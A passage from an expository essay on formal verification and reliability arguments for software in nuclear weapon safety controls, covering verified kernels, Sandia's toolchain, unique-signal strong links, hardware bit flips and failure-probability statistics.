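People who set out to prove a program correct also tend to design it carefully, and that design may explain some of the program's reliability. Armstrong, Evans and colleagues at Sandia suggest this in *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (2019), a set of slides about weapon controls. They point out that the HACMS drone software resisted attack although Ivory guarantees little beyond memory safety. They also cite a 2009 study by Woodcock and colleagues, which reported fewer faults when developers began from a formal model, even if they never verified the program.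 By contrast, researchers had formally analysed parts of LLVM after it was written, and random testing suggested that LLVM was no more robust than other compilers.

The group hypothesizes that designing a program for analysis makes it robust whether or not anyone does the analysis. It compares such programs with biological systems, which nobody has verified but cope with many unforeseen failures because of the constraints they evolved under. The analogy is loose, but the hypothesis is plausible, because a programmer who has to state an invariant will often simplify the code until the invariant is easy to state.

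It is harder to attribute the pattern inside CompCert to careful design, because the front end and middle end belonged to the same project and had the same lead developer. The unverified front end had six wrong-code bugs, and the verified middle end had none. Front ends are not especially prone to such bugs either. None of the GCC bugs that Yang and colleagues could assign to a stage was in the front end, although GCC is much older and its developers had had longer to fix front-end bugs. Fonseca and colleagues found the same division between verified and unverified code in each verified system they studied, and so have seL4's maintainers.

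The division may have another cause. Developers tend to leave out of a proof whatever is hard to specify, such as the C language's conversion rules or an operating system's network calls, and the code that handles these things is also prone to bugs. Even so, the proof probably explains much of the difference in CompCert, because the optimisations it covers are also notoriously easy to get wrong.

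It hardly matters for a drone whether the proof or the design is responsible, but it does for a claim like the one Walske required. Careful design supports a general expectation of few faults, while a proof supports a statement about every state in its model.

### Other verified kernels and deployments

seL4 is not the only verified kernel. Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues published CertiKOS in 2016, a framework for building kernels with proofs in Coq. It covers multicore kernels, which seL4's proofs do not. Fisher and colleagues list one version, a hypervisor of about 2,000 lines, which they class as a research prototype. A different group therefore obtained a kernel proof with a different proof assistant, so the result did not depend on something peculiar to Isabelle or to seL4's developers. seL4 is still the one with more practical use.

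Use of seL4 is growing from a small base. Heiser reports that NIO has sold electric cars with seL4 since 2024, that national security systems use it, and that the company MEP has built it into air-to-ground communication equipment. He also admits that seL4 is hard to use, because builders must supply everything that a microkernel leaves out. Most successful projects so far have either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university.

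Thousands of cars on the road expose a kernel to conditions that no test team would think of. But Heiser gives no operating hours or failure records for any of these systems, so their use shows that people can build products on seL4 but not how reliable those products are.

### Controllers for nuclear weapons

Sandia's engineers favour formal proof for weapon controls because the devices have strict requirements but are simple. Armstrong, Evans and colleagues compare most of these devices to a dishwasher in complexity.

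Control engineers usually design such devices as state diagrams, with boxes for states and arrows for the permitted moves between them. Many use a commercial tool called Stateflow, but it has no exact mathematical definition, which a proof needs. *A Domain-Specific Language for High-Consequence Control Software* (Armstrong and Hulette, 2019) therefore defines a restricted version of these diagrams called Q-Charts. For example, boxes can contain smaller boxes, but an arrow may cross only one border at a time.

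The restrictions make refinement straightforward. Suppose an engineer draws the two-key interlock with three states, *safe*, *waiting* and *armed*, and the only arrow into *armed* comes from *waiting*. The interlock therefore never arms without first waiting for the second key. The engineer then adds a condition that allows the move to *armed* only within 5,000 ms. This can only remove behaviours, so the earlier result still holds without a new proof. Armstrong and Hulette say that without some such way of dividing the problem, the work of analysis grows exponentially with the size of the design, and even modest designs become impractical to analyse.

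The diagrams then go through a set of programs called the Q tools. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, describe how Sandia verifies the software of weapon components:

1. An analyst reads the system specification, a Word document, and redraws it by hand as a state diagram.
2. The tools translate the diagram into Sandia's own specification language, QSpec, and from there into the input languages of several provers.
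3. The analyst does the same for the more detailed specification of the device. Two model checkers, NuSMV and Sandia's own MC3, establish that it refines the system specification.
4. The tools turn the device specification into statements about the C code, and a program called Frama-C proves that the code satisfies them.
5. CompCert translates the C code into machine code.

The chain has the same form as seL4's, but it relies mostly on automatic tools, which can produce a counterexample when a proof fails. Sandia also uses Coq for some components. In *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues tried an early version of the chain on example models and code, including some that violated the required properties. Verification correctly failed on those. This was a useful check on the tools, but it did not involve a real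 weapon controller.

The study of CompCert bears directly on the last step, and the other bug studies suggest where else to look for bugs. Morris Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantees for the linker, the preprocessor or the C library, and Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in this kind of supporting software. The circuits around the processor did not yet have layers of specification like those for the software. Analysts translated the requirements by hand and checked the design by model checking or random testing. The first step also depends on a person understanding a Word document correctly, and later proofs will not reveal a misreading.

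Morris Wright and colleagues qualify the dishwasher comparison. The controllers are small by industrial standards but have a long list of requirements, and the work depends on both their size and the number of requirements.

### Research and procurement plans

Sandia is also paying for research on the parts that these tools do not cover. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) describes a seven-year, $45 million programme. Its test cases are small controllers, each a state machine running directly on one processor core. The campaign plans to measure progress with three exercises:

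- *Rapid Reassessment* gives a team two weeks to update its judgement of a controller after a surprise, such as a failed test.
- *Rapid Build* gives a team six months to adapt a controller to new requirements.
- *100% Solution* removes the limit on cost and asks for a completely assured controller.

The planners assume the third is impossible but intend to aim for it. Their standard is far higher than a proof about source code because they count a corrupted compiler and a manufacturing defect among the threats. The campaign concentrates on controllers that fail to work when needed, the "always" half of always/never, so its results may be less informative about accidental arming.

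The US defence department's plans concern ordinary military software rather than warheads. After HACMS, a clause in the John McCain defence authorisation act required the department to study the programme's methods, as Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has since asked for a strategy to move DARPA's formal methods into production across the department. In May 2026, Shull described the work so far in *Provable Security*, a set of slides marked "pre-decisional".

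Shull, who oversees advanced computing and software at the department, counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's methods to military programmes. He also cites a 2025 assessment of one product, which found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. These are the department's own figures, and the slides do not describe how the assessors reached them. Pilot projects that run until 2028 should provide better data. Shull attributes the slow uptake so far to a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, difficulty fitting the tools into normal development and a lack of policy that rewards their use.

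As a remedy, he proposes letting programmes adopt the methods in five steps. A contractor would first deliver an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture, then a description of every valid input, then a certificate of memory safety. The fourth step requires proofs of stated properties. Only the fifth requires proofs of functional correctness and of security against defined threats. The developers of seL4 proved its functional correctness in 2009.

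## What happens when the hardware is damaged

Premise 3 of the case against software is that nobody can predict what a program will do in an accident. All the proofs about seL4 assume that the hardware works. Its developers say the proof no longer predicts what the kernel will do if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes a value in memory. Most users can accept that limit, because they only want a damaged computer repaired. But a nuclear weapon has to stay safe even while its wiring melts, which is what the strong link is for.

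The abnormal environments that Mueller and colleagues consider range from a power supply slightly out of specification to an aircraft crash and fire. For a processor, the milder conditions may be worse, because it may keep running and make mistakes when its supply voltage sags, whereas a fire that cuts the power stops it from sending any commands.

### The signal that opens a strong link

The unique signal is a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or type B. An event might be a short or a long pulse of voltage, or a push or a pull on a stiff cable. Inside the strong link, steel teeth hold the correct sequence. When an input arrives, there are three possibilities:

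- If it is the right event for the current position, the mechanism advances one position and waits.
- If it is the wrong event, the mechanism locks in its safe state.
- If it is neither an A nor a B, nothing happens.

A modern strong link has no electrical reset, so damaged hardware has only one chance to produce the signal pattern that opens it. The pattern is meant to protect against accidents, not thieves, so it is usually not secret, and designers care only about how likely the wreckage is to produce it.

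If each event had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of all 24 being right would be (1/2)²⁴, or 1 in 16,777,216. The designers refuse to rely on that figure because damaged equipment doesn't follow those odds.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bad pattern, 23 A's followed by one B. Coin tosses would produce it as rarely as any other pattern of that length. But a damaged circuit that sends an A 23 times in 24, on average, would produce it with a probability of (23/24)²³ × 1/24, or about 1.6 per cent. That is roughly 260,000 times its probability with coin tosses.

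They therefore choose the pattern so that fair coin tosses have close to the highest chance of matching it by accident. If the pattern has 12 A's and 12 B's, and the source sends each letter independently with probability *p* of an A, the chance of a match is *p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹². This is greatest when *p* is 1/2, so any bias in the source makes a match less likely.

A good pattern has nearly equal numbers of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, as well as equal numbers of As and Bs. A live wire swinging between two contacts could send A, B, A, B indefinitely, which would perfectly match a pattern that only alternates. The table gives the chance of a match from coin tosses and from the worst source in which each event depends at most on the previous one. The last column takes the first event as given, which explains the doubling in the bottom row.

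| Pattern | Coin tosses | Worst source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 A's, then B | 6 in 100 million | 1.6 in 100 |
| A and B alternating | 6 in 100 million | certain |
| ABAAAABAABAABBBBABBBBAAB | 6 in 100 million | 12 in 100 million |

The mathematics does not protect against a source with a longer memory, which could do better, so the designers add rules from engineering experience. For example, they allow no more than four identical events in a row, because natural processes tend to continue once they have begun. They also reject periodic or symmetrical patterns. A computer search through all possible patterns leaves a few tens of them.

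Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, also warns against assuming that the chance of accidentally duplicating a signal of *n* events is as low as (1/2)ⁿ. The safety case does not need a figure that low. Sandia's engineers rely on two subsystems together to meet the Walske limit for accidents, and aim to keep each one's chance of failure well below one in a thousand. A 24-event pattern could be a thousand times easier to duplicate than (1/2)ⁿ implies and still add only about 6 in 100,000 to that chance. Mueller and colleagues allow for unrecognised weaknesses making duplication that much easier, and describe the choice of 24 as partly engineering judgement.

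### Computers that carry the signal

The path from the crew to the strong link may include data buses and several computers. Three rules make it unnecessary to know what they will do in an accident:

1. The path carries each event separately.
2. No part of it stores any information about the correct pattern.
3. It handles every event in the same way, whatever the event's position in the sequence.

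Under these rules a burning processor may send A's, B's or nonsense. Like any other source of stray events in the wreckage, it could do harm only by producing all 24 events in the right order. The designers need to predict only how the strong link and the device where the crew enters the signal will behave. For the processors in between, they accept premise 3 completely.

Mueller and colleagues propose testing the second rule by asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part that would have to change stores some knowledge of the current pattern. The third rule forbids numbering the events, because a computer that had scrambled them could use the numbers to restore their order.

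The report's appendix on pitfalls, together with its chapter on the signal path, describes several ordinary computing practices that break the rules.

*Compression.* One older strong link needs 47 events. On some aircraft the crew typed eight digits instead, and software expanded each digit into a run of identical events. There are about 141 trillion sequences of 47 events but only 4.3 billion sequences of eight hexadecimal digits. The software therefore filtered out most of the wrong sequences an accident might have sent, which would have locked the strong link. By the report's formula, a source that chose each keystroke based on the previous one could have a one-in-four chance of typing the correct eight digits.

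A program may safely correct a garbled message to the event it most resembles, if it treats all messages alike. A program that looks up each message's position in a table could turn the first piece of garbage into the right first event, the second into the right second event, and so on.

A computer that confirms it has received the pattern needs something to compare it with. A stored copy could itself be a source of the signal. Storing only a scrambled version that nobody can easily reverse reduces that danger, but repeated attempts are still possible.

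The report requires a whole word for each event, where a word is the unit of data that a processor handles in one step. An event needs only one bit, but if a programmer packed all 24 events into one word, one faulty read could fetch the entire signal.

Some aircraft bombs are an exception to the rule against storage. A buffer holds the signal after the crew sends it and passes it to the strong link only after release, so that the crew can change their minds. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that such a buffer needs safety-critical attention. If the aircraft crashes after the crew has sent the signal, the buffer already holds the pattern that the wreckage was supposed to be unable to produce.

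This scheme lets a weapon designer use computers without trusting them, but only because the computers, unlike the two-key interlock, make no decisions.

### One flipped bit in the interlock

The interlock stores its state in a variable, `armed`, which is 0 when the interlock is safe and 1 when it is armed. Suppose a cosmic-ray particle flips the lowest bit from 0 to 1. The interlock arms, although nobody has touched a key. The model does not include this bit flip, which breaks the relation R that the refinement proof relies on, so the theorem does not cover what happens afterwards.

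Suppose key A turned three hours ago, so the `expired` flag is set, and a bit flip clears it. The code recomputes the gap between the turns every millisecond. If it sets the flag whenever the gap is at least 5,001, it will usually set the flag again on the next tick. About 8 per cent of the time, however, the 16-bit gap has recently wrapped round and is below 5,001, so the flag stays clear for up to five seconds. If the code sets the flag only when the gap is exactly 5,001, the flag may stay clear for more than a minute, and turning key B at any point in that time would arm the interlock.

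Both versions pass the refinement proof, because on a working machine the gap always reaches 5,001 as it grows. One recovers from the flip much faster, but an engineer concerned only with functional correctness has no reason to prefer it.

A bit flip can also change the program itself. On x86 processors, the short "jump if zero" and "jump if not zero" instructions have the opcodes 74 and 75 in hexadecimal, which differ in one bit. If a jump skips the arming step when `expired` is set, flipping that bit can make the program arm only when `expired` is set.

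Memory with error correction repairs most single bit flips when the processor reads the data. Mayo points out that it does not protect data while the processor is working on it. Some errors in memory also go undetected, and he estimates about one a day for one type of error-correcting memory on a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second. A small controller would see far fewer, but it would still need some defence against them.

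The programmer could replace `armed` with a 32-bit code word. The output would come on only if the word equaled a chosen arming value. The safe value would have every bit inverted, so all 32 bits would have to flip to change one into the other. If an accident filled the word with random bits, the chance of it matching the arming value would be 1 in 4.3 billion.

This defence works if the damage is confined to that word and the processor still follows its program. The program has to contain the arming value because it writes that value when the keys turn in time. By the test in the Sandia report, the program therefore stores the pattern. One faulty jump to the instruction that writes the value sets all 32 bits at once. The comparison also produces a single yes-or-no result, which another bit flip can change.

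Sandia's engineers considered something similar in the early 1970s, called the "forbidden format". They would have prohibited designers from using a chosen waveform for anything else, but would then have had to show that no equipment in the weapon system could produce it in an accident. They also found it impossible to identify a waveform that no designer would ever want.

A programmer could instead imitate the strong link in software. The program would check each event against the stored pattern, count the correct ones, lock if one was wrong, and turn on the output when the count reached 24. A proof could show that the output stays off until the program has received the whole pattern in order.

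In binary, 8 is 01000 and 24 is 11000, so after eight correct events, one flipped bit can replace the remaining sixteen. If no events have arrived, two flips are enough. The steel mechanism has to pass through every position in turn. A better way of storing the count would remove this shortcut, but the program would still contain the pattern and the means to turn on the output.

The designers could run the interlock on two processors, each controlling one of two switches in series on the arming line. A bit flip in one processor can close only one switch. If the processors disagree, the line stays off, which is safe. A flight computer that has to keep working needs at least three processors and a vote.

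Using two processors helps only to the extent that their failures are independent. Suppose each would arm wrongly in one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both do so in one accident in a million. But if a tenth of each processor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a surge on a shared power supply, both fail in about one accident in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often. The processors also share any omission in the specification, such as not covering the case where the key is left turned at power-on.

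The two strong links in a nuclear weapon have the same difficulty. Sandia gives them unrelated signal patterns so that if a stray connection carries the first link's signal to the second, it won't operate the second. But the designers need independence only between a few mechanical parts in separate places.

*Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores* (Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone, 2019) describes a version of seL4 that runs copies of nearly all the software, including the kernel, on separate cores of an ordinary processor. It does not duplicate the interfaces to devices that exist only once, and an arming output could be such a device. Cores on one chip also share its package and usually its power supply. The arrangement therefore protects much better against stray particles, which strike one place at a time, than against fire, which can damage all the cores at once.

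### Proofs about damaged circuits

A proof can cover damage if the model includes it. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2016), in *Leveraging Abstraction to Establish Out-of-Nominal Safety Properties*, use refinement for this purpose. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe the working circuit, in which every gate gives the output that its inputs determine.
2. Describe a damaged circuit, in which a broken gate may output 0 or 1 at any moment, for no reason.
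3. Prove that the damaged circuit still has the safety property.

The damaged circuit can behave in every way that the working one can, and in other ways too. In the terms of the seL4 proof, the working circuit refines the damaged one. A safety property proved for the damaged circuit therefore also holds for the working one, and it holds whatever sequence of wrong outputs the gate produces. Nobody has to estimate which failures are likely or assume that they are random.

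The method requires a modest safety property, because a circuit with a broken gate will not do everything it should. Mayo assumes the requirements for accidents are weaker than those for normal use, for instance a subset of them. The example in the 2016 paper is a turnstile controller, whose critical logic keeps a locked turnstile locked until somebody inserts a coin. A damaged turnstile may turn away people who have paid, as long as it does not open for people who haven't.

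The same method can guide the design of the interlock. If a single gate drives the arming line and may output anything when broken, the proof fails, because that gate can arm the weapon by itself. If the arming current has to pass through two switches, each controlled by its own gate, the proof succeeds with either gate broken, but not with both. Careful logic earlier in the circuit cannot replace the second switch, because nothing comes after the last gate to correct its output.

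In the turnstile study, Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette examined two networks of gates that computed the critical function in 20 tiers, and used the model checker NuSMV to check every possible flip of a single internal bit. No flip in the first 15 tiers of one network could corrupt the result, but a flip in the first tier of the other could. The two networks gave identical answers on working hardware, so a proof of functional correctness could not have revealed this difference.

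The difference lies in how errors spread. Mayo reports simulations of similar 20-gate networks that add two one-bit numbers. Errors tended to die out when gates had fewer than two inputs on average, and to spread when they had more. This is a useful design rule, but a modern processor has millions or billions of transistors, and its designers pack them closely for speed and cost, with little regard for whether errors die out.

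Some proofs cover hardware damage even though nobody intended them to. People often simplify a proof by letting part of a system behave arbitrarily, so the result still holds if that part fails. seL4's model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach. If a particle flips a bit in a logging program's memory, the theorem still applies, because a damaged logger is no worse than a malicious one. The theorem no longer applies if the flip is in the kernel's memory or in the tables that separate the programs.

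Armstrong and colleagues list radiation, heat and physical destruction as causes of failures that this method can describe. A gate may become stuck or erratic, and a broken sensor may send random values to the controller. The model of an arbitrary gate covers all of these failures, whatever sequence of 0s and 1s they produce.

Heat can also damage a circuit in ways the model excludes. A damaged gate may produce a voltage between 0 and 1, which one neighbouring gate reads as 0 and another as 1. The model can't represent this because it gives a damaged gate a single arbitrary output. Melted metal may also join two conductors that the circuit diagram keeps apart. An engineer can add such a join to the model, but a circuit with 1,000 conductors has 499,500 possible joins, and about 125 billion ways to have two at once. The worst join would connect the power supply directly to the arming line,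 bypassing all the logic, so no property of the logic could keep the weapon safe.

Sandia has worked on connecting a circuit's electrical behaviour to its logical model. The engineers simulate the damaged part as an electrical device, with continuous voltages, and find which bit errors it passes to the rest of the circuit. They then add those errors to the formal model, as Armstrong and colleagues explain. This could justify assuming one kind of damage and excluding another, but the result depends on the simulation. Mayo accepts that engineers must model the physical processes behind a failure to check that the abstract failure matches them.

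These proofs weaken premise 3. They show that people can prove a small circuit will never do certain things, even after damage of a specified kind. "Any one bit may flip" is a credible description of the damage from a stray particle, but nobody has a comparably complete description of what a fire does to a circuit board.

### What the burned boards imply for physical mechanisms

A defender of software can reply that physical mechanisms also depend on models, and that Sandia's models have been badly wrong. Engineers had predicted from assumptions about materials that the boards in the burned board room would keep electrical energy away from a weapon's critical areas. Weaver writes that the first experiments proved fundamental assumptions false and shocked even the safety engineers.

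The reply is correct but incomplete. Nobody could predict where the molten solder would flow just from knowing its melting point. Physics lets us predict the behaviour of a simple part far better than that of an assembly, and a circuit board in a fire is an assembly whether or not it runs software. So premise 3's contrast between software and hardware is partly one between complicated things and simple ones.

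The engineers chose to stop depending on the boards rather than try to model every one better. Within two years they had a design approach in which safety depended on a few parts they could study thoroughly, so much of what an accident does to the rest of the weapon no longer affected safety. A strong link still depends on a model, but that model covers only a few steel parts, a barrier and a component that melts early.

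The remaining models have weak points besides uneven heating. The Walske limit applies to any credible accident, and Cooper concedes that nobody has defined "credible" precisely. Weaver notes that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe, and he expects that future accidents or studies may expose more gaps.

Operational demands have also weakened the mechanisms. Sandia's first strong link used the 47-event signal, whose pattern has 36 A's and only 11 B's. By the report's formula, a source that tended to repeat itself could match that pattern with a probability of about 8 in a billion per attempt, roughly a million times the coin-toss figure. The link could also be reset remotely, so a fault could cause repeated attempts. The designers could promise only to delay an accidental match, and they planned for electrical faults lasting up to 30 days. Cooper attributes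 both the pattern and the remote reset to the operational constraints of the time.

Even so, the safety claim for a physical mechanism is stronger in a fire. A steel mechanism has to make 24 movements to become unsafe, and designers can burn and crush samples to look for other ways it could become unsafe. A processor with the authority to arm can become unsafe through a single change, whose location may differ with every new version of the chip or the program. A designer can reduce that risk with redundant processors and proofs about broken gates, but can remove it only by taking the authority away from the processor, as the unique signal does.

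## Whether a proof can support a failure probability

Premise 4 of the case against software is that nobody can justify a very small failure probability for it. The premise holds for a processor in a fire. Whether it holds for an undamaged machine is a separate question, because a proof is a different kind of evidence from the testing sceptics usually have in mind.

Engineers often state the figure as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function does not act correctly when needed. For the two-key interlock, a demand is any event that requires it to stay safe, such as someone turning the second key too late.

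### How many tests a small number needs

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability p, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability is below p, they need a run of successes so long that a program as bad as p would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n must be at least about 3/p.

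| Claim | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did similar arithmetic for programs that run continuously, such as those used in aircraft, reactors and the arming of nuclear warheads. If a computer may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

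Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a program that rarely receives input and that testers can run much faster than real time. The interlock is such a program. On a simulator that ran a thousand trials a second, three billion trials would take 35 days.

The harder requirement is that the trials match real use, with each kind of demand as common in the tests as it will be in service. Three billion trials of the original interlock would miss its fault if the testers never tried a gap of more than 60 seconds. The testers also need a reliable way to judge whether each result was right. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think such testing can give credible evidence for failure probabilities down to about one in ten thousand.

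Fixing faults during testing does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

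A developer who has repaired a fault may want to restart the count of successes from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, given no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. If the testers stop after a thousand hours, nearly all their confidence in a much larger figure has to come from what they believed before they started. Other evidence must justify that belief, whether they are testing a program or a steel switch.

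### Where the physical number comes from

Sandia's engineers get a failure probability of one in a million for a weapon's safety mechanisms by multiplication. If each of two subsystems fails in at most one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in at most one accident in a million. A third such subsystem lowers the limit to one in a billion. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and Weaver writes that it is extremely difficult, and often impossible, to show that a device is reliable to that level.

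Written out, the calculation is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Each factor needs support, and to establish the first by testing alone, Sandia would have to put 2,995 examples of a subsystem through representative accidents without a failure. Its engineers rely mainly on design margins instead. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can build a part for harsher conditions than it will meet and then trust it in milder ones. A strong link that survives 1100°F, for example, will almost certainly survive 900°F. Software has no comparable continuity, and the original interlock, for example, stays safe at a gap of 65,535 ms but arms at 65,536 ms.

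The second factor is harder to support because testing it would require accidents in which the first subsystem had already failed. If that happens once in a thousand accidents, engineers would need about three million accidents to collect 3,000 such cases, as many as they would need to test the whole claim directly.

Independence therefore rests on design and review. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, warns that multiplying the two figures "requires great confidence in the degree of independence achieved". He recommends separating the subsystems in space, using different materials and kinds of energy, and having review teams search for hidden connections. He also notes that people tend to overestimate independence. For example, an inspector who expects few errors in a colleague's work misses more of them. Butler and Finelli accept the independence assumption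 for physical failures of electrically isolated components, but call it "not provable or testable".

### Why two programs do not multiply

A software engineer might hope to do the same with two programs written by different teams. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

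Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2 per cent of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on 5 per cent of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one demand in a thousand. Even if the programs fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 of all demands, or one in 20,000. That is 50 times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

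The physical claim has the same arithmetic problem, because a hotter fire makes both subsystems more likely to fail. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied if each subsystem's figure of one in a thousand holds in every accident, however severe, and nothing else connects their failures. If one in a thousand is only an average over mild and severe accidents, the product can understate the risk. Brewer therefore asks for one in a thousand in all abnormal environments.

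### What a proof adds

A proof establishes that a program will have no failures of a stated kind if certain assumptions hold. Any such failure must therefore come from a false assumption:

P(failure) = P(an assumption is false) × P(failure, if one is false)

The assumptions here have to include the adequacy of the specification, or the equation will leave out failures that the specification permits.

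Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use an equation of this form to explain how regulators certify aircraft software. DO-178C, the main guidance for such software, lists 71 objectives for its most critical level and 26 for the lowest level they discuss. Most of these are checks on documents and code, and none measures a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues argue that meeting more objectives makes people more confident that the program has no serious faults at all. If that confidence is 99 per cent, the chance of completing any number of flights without a software failure is at least 99 per cent. By contrast, a program with even a tiny probability of failing on every flight will almost certainly fail over enough flights.

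A 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault is far too high for a weapon, but a proof and a test campaign together can support a much lower failure probability than either can alone. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent confident, before testing, that the interlock has no dangerous faults. If it has one, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. The chance that a faulty program passes r tests and then fails on the next demand is q(1 − q)ʳ. This chance is highest, at about 0.37/r, when q is about 1/r. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared in the tests, and a rarer one is unlikely to appear on the next demand.

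Multiplying by the 0.01 chance of a fault, and dividing by 0.99 to allow for the program having passed, gives at most about 0.0037/r. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1.2 in a million, whatever the value of q. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about 3.7 million tests instead of a billion or more. The risk adds up over many demands, but it cannot exceed the original 1 per cent chance of a fault.

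This calculation follows a worst-case method that Rushby and colleagues take from Strigini and Povyakalo. It still requires tests that match real use, and the bound is 11 times as high with 90 per cent confidence instead of 99 per cent.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby apply this reasoning to systems with two channels, separate components that can each perform the safety function. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either channel can shut the reactor down. The primary channel had to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The secondary channel does much less and does not depend on software, so a claim that its design has no faults is more plausible.

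They call a channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p(A) be the probability that channel A fails on a demand, and p(B) the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Being imperfect is a permanent property of B, the same on every demand, so it tells an assessor who already knows p(A) nothing about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

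P(system fails) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has one chance in a hundred of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The failure probabilities of two ordinary programs cannot be multiplied in this way, because a demand that makes one fail is more likely to make the other fail.

The result depends on four conditions:

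- Either channel can make the system safe by itself, and the two share hardly any equipment.
- "Perfect" refers to the failures that matter for safety. A valid proof of correctness is strong evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.
- The assessor adds random hardware failures separately.
- The assessor knows both probabilities, or at least has no reason to doubt them both at once.

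The last condition is rarely true. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor should wonder whether B's developers did too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for causes common to both channels, and suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value. This doubles the total in the example to about 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Improving the channels then helps very little. If p(A) and p(B) were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

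An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why C matters. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system gave control to whichever seemed healthier. It chose one that could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Each part followed its requirements, and the mistake was in how those requirements defined a healthy computer.

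A weapon designer could use the same arrangement by requiring two channels to agree before the weapon arms, so that either can keep it safe. Channel A might be conventional software and channel B a small program with a proof. Either channel could also block an authorised launch by mistake. Littlewood and Rushby analyse the equivalent problem in a reactor, where either channel can cause an unnecessary shutdown, and count it among the drawbacks of adding a second channel.

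### Putting a number on an assumption

All these calculations need a probability that an assumption is false, and there is no agreed way to estimate it. Littlewood and Strigini raised this difficulty in 1993, pointing out that even someone who knew a proof was wrong would not know whether the program failed often or hardly ever. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time.

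Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand is credible. They base that range on Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), which lists what can go wrong in formal verification and proposes how much weight to give each danger. They admit that they have "little idea what values might be assessed in practice", because people have no experience of making such estimates.

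A track record would help, but it would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for the chance that a method will succeed next time, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded in all of its n previous uses and there is no other evidence. Engineers would need 98 comparable programs that had all turned out to be perfect to support a figure of 99 per cent, and 9,998 to support 99.99 per cent. The record of verified programs in service is much too short for that.

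The limited record gives reason for caution. The faults that seL4's maintainers fixed in July 2026 affected three of the six kinds of configuration that now have a proof of functional correctness. An assessor who had given the kernel in each of those six a 99 per cent chance of perfection would have been badly overconfident. A single-purpose interlock deserves a higher estimate than a general kernel, though, because it can run on a simpler processor and depends on fewer assumptions.

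Rushby and colleagues propose two ways to collect better evidence. One is to ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives address. The other is to count how many such systems have already run for years without that kind of failure.

### Faults that every copy shares

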